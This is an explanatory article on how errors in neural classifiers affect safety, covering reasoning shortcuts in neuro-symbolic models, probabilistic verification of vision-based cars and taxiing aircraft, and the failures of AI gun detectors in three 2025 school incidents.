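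The effect of the data is easier to see in arithmetic. Researchers often train these models to add handwritten digits, giving them only the sum as a label. Suppose the training data contains only 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, and the network reads each digit separately. It could read 2 as 4 and 3 as 1 and still get the first sum right. There are 6 ways to get the first sum right and 10 ways to get the second, so 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the data. If we add 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8, only the correct reading fits. The network must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10, after which 4 + 5 = 9 determines 4, 3 + 5 = 8 determines 3, and 2 + 3 = 5 determines 2.

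Complete data is not always enough, as the driving rule showed. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives an example in which the label is only whether the sum of the digits is odd or even. A network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get every label right.

The range of possible networks matters because a network that reads two digits together can mix them up, for instance by swapping them, without changing the sum. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of model on all 100 pairs of digits and kept only those that fitted the data almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of the models of each kind had learned a shortcut. When they made the network read each digit separately, none of the models learned a shortcut, because the data includes pairs such as 7 + 7 = 14, and a network that reads both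 images in the same way can only get 14 by reading each as 7.

The usual loss compares only the final answers. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) had already pointed out that shortcuts can affect any model whose training loss doesn't reflect the quality of its concepts, however the model reasons.

### When the right answers guarantee the right concepts

In some tasks, a network that gives the right answers must have learned the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues' overview sets out the conditions:

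1. The image determines which concepts are present, and the concepts determine the answer through a correct rule.
2. Only the intended assignment fits all the training cases.
3. If the network is torn between two combinations that lead to different answers, the system is less sure of its answer than it would be for a single combination.

If these conditions hold and data is unlimited, any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended concepts, at least for the combinations that appear in training. The third condition excludes systems that could reach full confidence in an answer by blending contradictory reports. Common probabilistic methods satisfy it.

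Engineers can check the second condition before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as checking whether the constraints have exactly one solution. It attributes shortcuts to symmetries, such as two concepts that can be swapped without changing any answer. "Pedestrian" and "red light" can be swapped in the first driving rule, but not in the rule for the ambulance.

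Real networks get some answers wrong, and the guarantee weakens quickly when they do. The overview reports a result by Wang and colleagues that if a network reads k inputs separately, the bound on its concept error shrinks only as fast as the k-th root of its answer error. With two digits, reducing the answer error by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the concept error by only a factor of 10.

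### Right sums from wrong digits

Experiments by Marconato and colleagues in 2023 show how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. In one, they trained a network on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, each with either two even digits or two odd ones. A network trained this way can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. It reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which is still 12, and all the other even sums in the training data are also correct.

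They tested DeepProbLog, which calculates answers with probabilistic logic, and two methods that use the rule to penalise inconsistent reports during training. They also tested DeepProbLog on the dashcam images. The scores are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive reports that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Model | Score for answers | Score for concepts |
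|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Adding digits | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Adding digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

The researchers chose the digit pairs to make shortcuts possible, so the near-zero scores show that such failures can happen, but not that they are typical. The driving result is more realistic but harder to interpret. When the researchers also trained the model on labels for all 21 concepts, its concept score rose from 39.4 to only 60.5. Shortcuts can explain much of that difference, but the rest of the shortfall must come from something else, such as difficult images or bad labels.

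### Labelling concepts, and the alternatives

Remedies work by ruling out assignments. For the driving rule, the formulas in the 2023 paper give these numbers:

| Addition to the training | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Concept labels for images with only a pedestrian | 9 |
| Concept labels for images with only a pedestrian or only a red light | 3 |
| Concept labels for all images | 1 |
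| A penalty unless the network reports different cases differently | 6 |
| Correct decisions for emergencies as well | 4 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they take the most work. The dashcam collection has about 16,000 training images, so labelling 21 concepts in each takes some 336,000 yes-or-no judgments. The labels did not fully solve the problem. The model's score for decisions fell from 71.4 to 68.2, and it still confused the concepts behind left turns because the annotators had often marked them as absent when they were present. A large vision-language model could supply the labels with less human work, but according to the overview, such models can get basic visual concepts wrong, and their errors would then enter the training.

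A few labels may be enough in theory but still fail in practice. In the task with 16 digit pairs, labelling just the 4s and 9s leaves only one assignment that fits. Even with those labels, the three models had concept scores of 0.1, 21.5 and 0.2, because training did not find that assignment.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes using one labelled image per concept as an anchor and favouring assignments in which other images of the concept resemble it. This takes little labelling, but according to the overview, it works only if images of the same concept form a recognisable cluster. Pedestrians, who include a child on a scooter and a man carrying a ladder, look less alike than 7s do. The method did not remove every shortcut on the dashcam images, according to the overview.

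Training on several tasks at once can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues used only the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network trained on sums can misread all four digits, taking 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4, and still get all three sums right. But it would calculate the product of 1 and 3 as 0 × 4 = 0 instead of 3. When the researchers trained the models on sums and products together, the concept scores rose from 0 to at least 98.3.

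For the car, the second task could be driving in emergencies. In the four assignments that remain, the network always reports pedestrians correctly and can be wrong only about whether there is also a red light. This requires someone to collect correct decisions for emergencies, including ones with pedestrians in the road. Designers also have to choose the second task well, because learning a second rule that treats pedestrians and red lights alike would leave all 27 assignments in place.

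An entropy term takes much less work to add. It changes the loss to reward the network for using all the concepts about equally often over many images, which discourages it from labelling everything a red light. It doesn't specify which name belongs to which object, so a complete swap can score just as well as the intended assignment. On the dashcam images, it raised the concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 without harming the decisions. On the 16 digit pairs, it didn't help two of the models, and it raised the third's concept score to 53.9 but lowered its score for sums from 98.1 to 81.9. Combining it with the labels for 4 and 9 achieved far more than either remedy alone, bringing the three concept scores to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6.

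In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead changed how the network connects to the rules. They tied each output to exactly one logical statement and found fewer shortcuts on digit tasks than with methods that pass probabilities to the rules.

Another option is to rename the concepts after training. If the network has swapped pedestrians and red lights, a tester with some labelled images can discover this and swap the names back. But renaming cannot recover the difference if the network outputs "red light" for both.

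### Models that report their doubts

If engineers can't remove a shortcut, they can at least try to make the network uncertain about the concepts it affects. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several networks on the same decisions and reward each new one for predicting different concepts from the others. One may label pedestrians as red lights, and another may label red lights as pedestrians. The system averages their predictions, so it remains confident about green lights, on which the networks agree, and becomes uncertain about pedestrians and red lights.

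This is useful because ordinary models can assign high confidence to wrong concepts. On the dashcam images, the gap between DeepProbLog's confidence in its concepts and their actual accuracy averaged 84 percentage points. BEARS reduced the gap to 58 points across all concepts, which is still large. For the concepts that determine whether the car drives forward or stops, the gap fell from 75 points to 14.

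High confidence in the final answer does not show that a model has read its inputs correctly. In a digit task, models got at least 90% of the sums right, with similarly high confidence, while reading only about 43% of the digits correctly. On pairs of digits not seen together in training, their accuracy on sums dropped almost to zero, although they read the digits about as well as before. A tester who had measured only the sums would have had no reason to expect this drop.

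Averaging has to preserve the connection between concepts. Suppose there is a pedestrian and no red light, and the system gives each concept a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as independent, it gives a 0.25 probability that both are absent, and therefore that the car should "go" with someone in the road. BEARS avoids this by keeping the networks separate. Each one predicts either a pedestrian or a red light, so all of them lead to "stop".

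For the ambulance, the average gives a 50% chance of a pedestrian. A cautious designer can require the ambulance to stop unless that chance is very low, but it will then also stop at many red lights it could safely pass. Training time grows with the number of networks, and the researchers found that five to ten were enough.

BEARS's uncertainty can also help people choose which images to label. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects BEARS was least certain about. Concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests, but levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by an ordinary model's uncertainty.

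### Testing the pedestrian detector itself

Building an error model for "pedestrian" requires comparing the network's "pedestrian" outputs with a reference standard, which takes far fewer labels than training. If the network never outputs "pedestrian", a tester will probably notice after checking ten labelled images of pedestrians.

Detecting subtler shortcuts requires a confusion matrix for combinations of concepts, not only for each concept separately. One of the 27 assignments is correct except that it reports only "red light" when a red light and a pedestrian are both present. In the invented test, it detects 80 of the 100 pedestrians, as an ordinary detector with 80% sensitivity would. The 20 it misses are all the pedestrians at red lights, where the ambulance relies on it.

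A tester without concept labels can train several networks and compare where they detect pedestrians. If two networks make the same decisions but detect pedestrians in different places, at least one of them is wrong. If their detections match, they may still have learned the same shortcut.

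## Safety proofs that rely on a fallible classifier

Proofs about control software usually assume that its inputs are correct. Such a proof can establish that a car stops whenever its detector reports a pedestrian, but it does not cover the pedestrians the detector misses. Once a tester has measured how often the detector is wrong, engineers can include the error rates in a proof about the whole car and calculate the probability that it stops for pedestrians despite the detector's mistakes.

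### A car that must stop for pedestrians and nothing else

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, worked through this calculation for a simulated car. The road has 65 cells, and beside cell 57 is a stretch of pavement with a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on it. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop in cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there, and it must never stop in an earlier cell. In temporal logic, where "always" means "at every step", the rules are roughly:

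- always: if there is a pedestrian, the car is either before cell 56 or stopped in cell 56
- always: if there is no pedestrian, the car is not stopped in cell 56
- always: the car is not stopped before cell 56

The last rule closes a loophole. Without it, a car that parked in cell 10 and stayed there would obey the other two.

These rules are about what is really on the pavement, but the car's controller receives only a label. The classifier produces a new label at every step, and the controller treats it as true. Badithela and her co-authors chose this confusion matrix for the example, with a column for each true situation:

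| Label | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "Object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "Empty" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

If the label is "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan to stop the car in cell 56. If it is "object", the car slows to one cell per step. If it is "empty", the car speeds up to its limit. During each time step, the speed can change by only one cell per step.

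### From errors to transition probabilities

The next step is to turn the matrix into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Each state consists of the car's cell and speed. Each true situation has its own chain, so if there is a pedestrian, all the probabilities come from the pedestrian column.

Suppose the car is in cell 46 and moving at four cells per step. Whatever the label, its next cell is 50. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow to three, so the probability of that transition is 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15. The label "empty" makes it speed up to five, with probability 3/15. In general, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of the matrix entries for all the labels that make the controller take the car from s to s′:

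Pr(s, s′) = Σ C(label, true situation)

The probability of a journey is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, and the probability of obeying the rules is the sum of the probabilities of all the journeys that obey them. Programs called probabilistic model checkers calculate this automatically, even for chains with billions of states.

One of the journeys is simple enough to check by hand. A car starts in cell 1 at ten cells per step. If it slows down at every step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops exactly in cell 56. It has no room to spare, so a single "empty" label makes it overshoot. For the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" will slow it down. At the tenth it is moving at one cell per step, and "object" would keep it rolling, so only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping is therefore:

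(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times too high. The car stops for about 9% of pedestrians, not 90%.

### What the matrix leaves out

Multiplying the ten probabilities assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but the car is classifying the same person at every step. If the classifier misses a pedestrian whose green coat blends into a hedge, it will probably miss them again a moment later.

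At the opposite extreme, the first label stays fixed for the whole approach. In 10/15 of cases the label is "pedestrian" at every step and the car stops. In the rest, the car rolls or speeds past. The probability of stopping is now 10/15, or about 0.67, which is more than seven times as high as before. The confusion matrix is unchanged, and the classifier still labels 10/15 of pedestrians correctly at each step.

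The matrix alone is consistent with any probability from 0 to 10/15. The probability would be 0 if the errors were spread out so that every approach contained at least one fatal mistake. This is possible because each of the first nine steps has a 3/15 chance of an "empty" label, and these chances add up to more than 1.

Whether errors are assumed to be independent also affects what a designer should do. A car that never exceeds one cell per step needs only one correct label, at the last moment, so it stops for 10/15 of pedestrians whether errors are independent or labels stay fixed. Lowering the speed limit from ten cells per step to one raises the probability of stopping from 9% to 67% if errors are independent, but makes no difference if labels stay fixed. To find out which assumption is right, a tester needs sequences of images of the same pedestrian, not unrelated photographs. An error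 model for a moving car therefore has to include how errors depend on one another, as well as how common they are.

### Precision, recall and conflicting rules

Designers of driving systems often favour high recall, the share of pedestrians the classifier detects, over high precision, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Badithela and colleagues tested several combinations of the two on a car with a speed limit of five. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped for more pedestrians but also stopped more often when nobody was there, which violates another requirement. They concluded that maximising either measure could not satisfy all the requirements.

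The size of the conflict can be calculated simply for the slowest car, because a single label decides what it does. The matrices used for this test treat the three situations as equally common, so at recall r and precision p the car stops for a share r of pedestrians and stops needlessly in a share r(1/p − 1)/2 of the other cases. With recall and precision both at 90%, it stops for 90% of pedestrians and needlessly in 5% of the other cases. If a lower cut-off raises recall to 99% but reduces precision to 60%, it misses 1% of pedestrians but stops needlessly in 33% of the other cases. (I chose these pairs for illustration.) The model checker can calculate both figures for any cut-off, but someone has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid missing one pedestrian.

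### An aircraft on a taxiway

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to a real neural network, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet. TaxiNet uses a photograph of a taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a controller then steers the plane back towards the line. The researchers divided the estimates into five positions and three headings, and replaced the camera and the network with confusion matrices from 11,108 images. They then calculated the probability that the plane would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees from the line.

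The network classified position correctly for 62.39% of the images and heading correctly for 69.99%. When the plane was pointing straight ahead, the network classified it as pointing left 30.4% of the time, so a plane on the centreline would turn right unnecessarily. When the plane was pointing left, the network classified its heading correctly 95.7% of the time.

To reduce these errors, the researchers added a run-time guard, which checks each image while the system is operating. They had found patterns in the network's internal activity that were associated with large errors, and the guard rejected images that produced those patterns. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on these rose to 65.78% for position and 76% for heading. The calculated risk of both kinds of failure also fell. But for planes slightly to the right of the line, accuracy on position fell from 65.8% to 62.8%.

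After a rejection, the system takes another photograph, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The Markov chain treats these photographs as independent draws, so the probability of ten rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. The independence assumption is as doubtful here as in the fast-car example, since glare on the lens that causes one rejection will probably cause the next. In the extreme case where all ten photographs get the same verdict, the system gives up 17.9% of the time.

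Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed source, and that this source does not change when the plane is in use. They also treat errors in position and heading as independent of each other, to keep the model simple.

### Error rates that are themselves uncertain

Each entry in a confusion matrix is an estimate from a limited number of images. In the TaxiNet data, the network never reported "right" for the 2,101 images in which the plane pointed left, so the Markov chain gives this mistake a probability of zero. Even if the images are independent, zero errors in 2,101 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.14%, at 95% confidence.

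Small uncertainties also compound over a journey. In the fast-car example, suppose the tester knows only that the 12/15 probability lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and the 10/15 probability between 0.60 and 0.73. The probability of stopping could then be anywhere from 4.5% to 17%, even if errors are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated such ranges for TaxiNet, but only for journeys of up to four steps, because longer ones took more than two hours to compute. Without the ranges, 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

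Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, warn that using single probability estimates to model perception can lead to an unsafe car being wrongly verified as safe. They replace each probability with an interval and calculate the worst result the intervals allow. The intervals also account for an error that more data would not remove. A model might treat all distances between 10 and 20 metres as one state, although a detector finds far more obstacles at 10 metres than at 20. An average for the whole state would overstate detection at 20 metres, so they estimate how detection changes within the state and widen the interval to match. They tested the method on automatic braking in a driving simulator, with the YOLO11 object detector. Unlike those of simpler methods, their safety estimates were cautious enough in these tests.

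Dependence between successive labels still matters when the proof uses intervals. If a label stays fixed for the whole approach, the probability of getting it again after the first step is 1, far outside any interval a tester would derive from the matrix.

### A misleading stripe, and darkness

A network's errors can persist long enough to cause a failure. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) used a flight simulator to look for starting positions from which a taxiing plane, guided by a network like Boeing's, would leave the runway. From one position in the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the plane towards it and off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the plane completed its journey.

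At night the plane also got past the marking safely, because the network could not detect the marking in the dark. But elsewhere on the runway, the network could not detect the centreline in the dark, and the plane left the runway from a position that had been safe in the morning.

These errors depend on the plane's position and the light level, which change little from one frame to the next, so a second photograph of the marking would look almost the same as the first. They are also easy to miss in testing, since a random search took 145 simulations on average to find one failure caused by the marking. They would appear in a confusion matrix as a slightly higher error rate for the whole runway.

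Lighting made a large difference to the accuracy of Boeing's network too. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The earlier figure of about 70% was an average over both groups and isn't accurate for either.

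They built a separate Markov chain for each condition and joined the chains together to represent journeys on which the light changes. Each journey had two stretches of 20 steps, and an error meant straying too far from the centreline or turning too far from it. The plane had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead:

| Light on the two stretches | Highest probability of an error |
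|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Single model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model behaves as if the light were drawn at random again at every step, so noon and dusk could alternate from one photograph to the next. Its 30.7% is a reasonable average, since the figures in the table would give about 29% if half of all journeys were bright throughout and half were dark. But an airport that relied on the average would not learn that the system is fairly safe in good light and may fail on more than half of its journeys in the dark. Separate models would show this difference, and the airport could then restrict the system to daylight.

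Watson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner. The car's highest probability of an error was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns, so a designer might allow it only on clockwise tracks.

### When nobody knows what conditions will come

An operator often can't say in advance when the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore proved a rule for unknown sequences. The designer looks for a set of starting conditions with two properties. From anywhere in the set, the probability of an error on the next stretch is at most ε, whatever the light. And if there is no error, the plane finishes the stretch back in the set, ready for the next one. The probability of an error over k stretches, in any order, is then at most:

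1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions, they found a suitable set with ε = 0.306. The limit is 31% for one stretch, 52% for two and 84% for five. The 52% is lower than the 55.1% in the table because it applies to different starting conditions. If every stretch is bright, ε can be 0.01, and the limit for five stretches is about 5%.

The rule is sound but cautious, since it treats every stretch as the worst one. It also covers only the conditions that someone has listed and photographed. A wet taxiway at sunset, for example, is neither "bright" nor "dark", and Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work. They advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the models greatly simplify the real systems.

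Using separate models for bright and dark images accounts for only part of the dependence between errors. Each model still treats errors at different steps as independent, given the plane's position and heading relative to the centreline. Neither model includes how far along the runway the plane is, so neither could represent a marking at one spot that causes the network to make errors for several frames.

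### Conformal prediction

Another approach, conformal prediction, avoids modelling the dependence. It uses data held out from training to find a limit that a new error will stay below with a chosen probability.

Suppose a tester has 99 held-out photographs and knows how far off the network's estimate of the car's position was in each. To get a limit that holds 95% of the time, the tester sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 95th, say 40 centimetres. A new photograph's error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than this limit. So the new error is at most 40 centimetres with at least 95% probability. With N photographs and an allowed failure rate of α, the limit is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

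For a label such as "pedestrian", which is either right or wrong, the usual version returns a set of labels that contains the true one with the chosen probability. The car could then brake whenever "pedestrian" is in the set.

The method needs no assumptions about how the network works, but it does need the old and new errors to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Independent photographs from the same source meet this condition, but photographs from June are not exchangeable with one from a foggy night in November. Successive frames of one journey are generally not exchangeable either, because the errors may grow as the car approaches a corner.

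A tester can get round the problem of successive frames by calculating a separate limit for each step and making each one strict enough that they all hold at once. If a 90-step journey may fail 5% of the time overall, each step may fail only 0.056% of the time. The tester would need at least 1,799 journeys to get any limit, and it would be very loose.

It is better to treat a whole journey as one item of data and record its largest error. If each journey starts afresh under the same conditions, the journeys are exchangeable, even if the errors within each one depend on one another. If a coat blends into a hedge for ten frames, the ten related errors affect only the single value recorded for that journey. The disadvantage is that the worst moment of a journey then determines the error limit for every other moment.

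### Different limits for different places

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) reduce this disadvantage by letting the limit depend on the car's position. They divide the possible positions into regions, record each journey's largest error within each region, and calculate a limit for every region. The regions' allowed failure rates add up to 5%, so the probability that at least one limit fails is at most 5%. An optimisation program chooses the borders between regions and can give each region a different share of the 5%.

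They then calculate every position the car could reach if the errors stay within the limits. They prove that the real car stays within these "reachable sets" for the whole journey with a probability of at least 95%. If the sets do not touch a wall, the car avoids the wall with at least that probability.

They compared their method with an earlier one whose limits depend on the time step instead of the place. One test used Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, with a network estimating its position from blurred images. The other used a simulated racing car, a tenth of full size, taking a corner. Smaller reachable sets are better, because they rule out more:

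| Test | Limits depend on | Total size of reachable sets | Test journeys within the limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Place (7 regions) | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time step | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | Place (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time step | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

The gain for Mountain Car was about a fifth, but it took five times the computing time. The gain for the racing car was almost nothing, though its guaranteed distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres. The two results slightly below 95% do not contradict the theory, because the guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of held-out journeys.

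Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a test of distribution shift because the network was trained on images without blur. But the held-out journeys used to set the limits were also blurred. The result shows that the method can give valid limits for a network under poor conditions if the tester has already collected data under those conditions. It does not show that limits from clear images would hold for blurred ones. The journeys also have to come from the same controller, because a new controller would take the car to different places, where the network might make different errors.

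### What the theorems guarantee

Each of these theorems is conditional. The mathematics establishes that a conclusion follows from certain premises, and the premises come from measurements or from someone's judgment:

| Source | What follows | What has to be true of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues | The exact probability of obeying the rules | The matrix applies at every step, and errors are independent |
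| Cleaveland and colleagues | A lower limit on the probability of staying safe | The test data represents the conditions of use |
| Watson and colleagues | An upper limit on errors for any sequence of listed conditions | The list is complete, and each condition has fixed error rates |
| Geng and colleagues | Reachable sets that hold for at least 95% of journeys | New journeys are exchangeable with the held-out ones |

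In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) give a safety guarantee that accounts for how well the original data fits a new environment. They calculate intervals for the error rates in the original environment and use these to derive a lower limit on the probability of a safe journey. They then collect journeys in the new environment to estimate the probability that its error rates fall within those intervals. The resulting guarantee includes both probabilities, as in "we are 90% confident that at least 98% of journeys here are safe".

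If the new environment is very different, the confidence drops but the 98% stays the same. At 30% confidence, the operator knows that the old proof probably doesn't apply, but not how dangerous the car has become. Peper and colleagues' method also requires the true positions for the new journeys, so someone has to take measurements in the new place before the guarantee is meaningful there.

Driving data cannot settle what "pedestrian" means. In the temporal-logic rules, it is a variable whose true value the tester supplies, just as a proof about a rule against harm would need someone to specify a variable for harm. Checking the network against labelled images would show whether it had learned to report red lights as pedestrians, but not whether the labellers had made a questionable decision. Suppose they put people on electric scooters under "other object". The controller slows down for objects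 but does not stop, so a car whose classifier matched the labels perfectly would obey all three rules while driving past every scooter rider waiting to cross.

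## Gun detectors in schools

Hundreds of American schools use classifiers to detect visible firearms in video from ordinary security cameras, a much narrower task than recognising every weapon. When a label is wrong, police may arrive with guns drawn. In three incidents in 2025, the process failed at different points between the camera and the police.

### From a camera frame to a police car

Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* names Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI as the main suppliers of this software. The steps are roughly the same in Omnilert's and ZeroEyes' systems:

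1. A camera records a frame, and the software labels the objects in it, such as a dog, a person or a possible gun.
2. The software gives the possible gun a score, which estimates how likely it is to be a real one. If the score reaches a cut-off, the software sends the image to an analyst.
3. The analyst, who works for the company, dismisses the image or passes it on.
4. The school or the police receive an alert and decide how to respond.

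ZeroEyes told Undark that its analysts' screens stay blank until the software finds a possible gun. The analysts can therefore stop false alarms, but they can't catch a gun the software misses.

Some districts add a second review. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says the district's own safety staff validate or cancel each alert from Omnilert, and call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the same alerts "for awareness purposes".

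"Gun" has a loose meaning in these systems. Baltimore County describes an alert as a response to an object believed to have certain characteristics of a firearm, and a good replica has those characteristics too. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 fake and real guns, so it apparently counts detecting a replica as a success. No list of characteristics covers objects that are weapons only because someone intends to use them that way.

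### Antioch High School: no gun in view

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school was using Omnilert's software, which the district had agreed to buy in 2023 for $1 million over two years, according to Gizmodo. The software produced no alert for his pistol, though it detected the guns of the police officers who arrived later.

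The district and the company explained the failure differently. According to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025), a district spokesperson said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the gun was not visible and that the software had not failed to recognise it. About a year after the shooting, the company told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the student had not brandished the gun in view of any that were running the software. It now advises schools to turn the software on for every suitable camera. In a later statement to WPLN News, it said its detection system "simply was not present" in the area.

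These explanations call for different remedies. If the gun was too far away, the district needs to know how detection falls off with distance. If the pistol was inside a jacket, no camera could have found it. If the nearest cameras weren't running the software, somebody had either decided where to use it or never considered the question.

A test on photographs of guns would miss all of these problems, because every photograph in the test shows a gun. Let v be the share of incidents in which a camera running the software gets a clear view of the gun before the first shot, and s the software's sensitivity when it does. The share of incidents in which the school gets a warning is then:

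v × s

If v is 40% and s is 95%, the school gets a warning in 38% of incidents. Improving the software until s is 99% raises this to only 39.6%, whereas more cameras could raise v a great deal. (These numbers are invented.)

The gunman fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria, according to Metro Nashville. An alert at the cafeteria door would have left almost no time to act, so the software could not have helped much unless he had shown the gun earlier.

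In May 2026, the wounded student sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit its product (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). In effect, he complains that the school bought a detector without an adequate error model. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

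### Kenwood High School: a cancelled alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School, in a suburb of Baltimore. They had finished football practice and were waiting for a ride home. Omnilert's software flagged an object in his hand, and the company's analysts passed the alert on.

The district's timeline runs as follows:

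| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The human check worked and took two minutes, but the cancellation did not reach everyone who needed to know about it. According to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, five people from the school system and ten from the police had received the alert. The principal opened it on a phone and enlarged the image. The inspector found that someone who did this could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the text only after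 the police had cleared the school grounds.

The students sued on 17 November 2026. In their complaint, summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, they allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and that the officers made all four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. They also allege that one officer said, "It's the Omnilert," and another thanked the boys for not running away. The district had already acknowledged that staff needed more training.

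Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. If the inspector is right, adding pictures of crisp bags to the training data might do little good, because the software would need examples of people holding many different objects at the hip.

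The inspector recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app so that they all see alerts in the same format. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes on *Omnilert*, a web page about the lawsuit, that police dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending anyone, and that cancellations go into their system automatically. These changes would have stopped the police response despite the principal's mistake.

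### Lawton Chiles Middle School: the analysts see a rifle too

In the third case, the company's own human check failed. On 9 December 2025, police in Oviedo, Florida, received an alert from ZeroEyes about a man in camouflage at Lawton Chiles Middle School. He appeared to be pointing a weapon down a hallway, holding it like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched the classrooms.

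Dispatchers then looked at the picture more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a musical instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The officer found a student in the band room who had a clarinet and was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day.

In its brochure *Trusted by Design*, ZeroEyes presents human review as the answer to this sort of mistake. The company promises that a trained analyst verifies every alert and argues that AI alone "shouldn't make life-critical calls". Its analysts are mostly military and police veterans, and one of them had approved the clarinet image.

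Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, defended the decision. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," he told the Post. The student seemed to be aiming at a door, and Alaimo thought it was better to send the police than not to. The principal's letter asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, though the student told police he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet.

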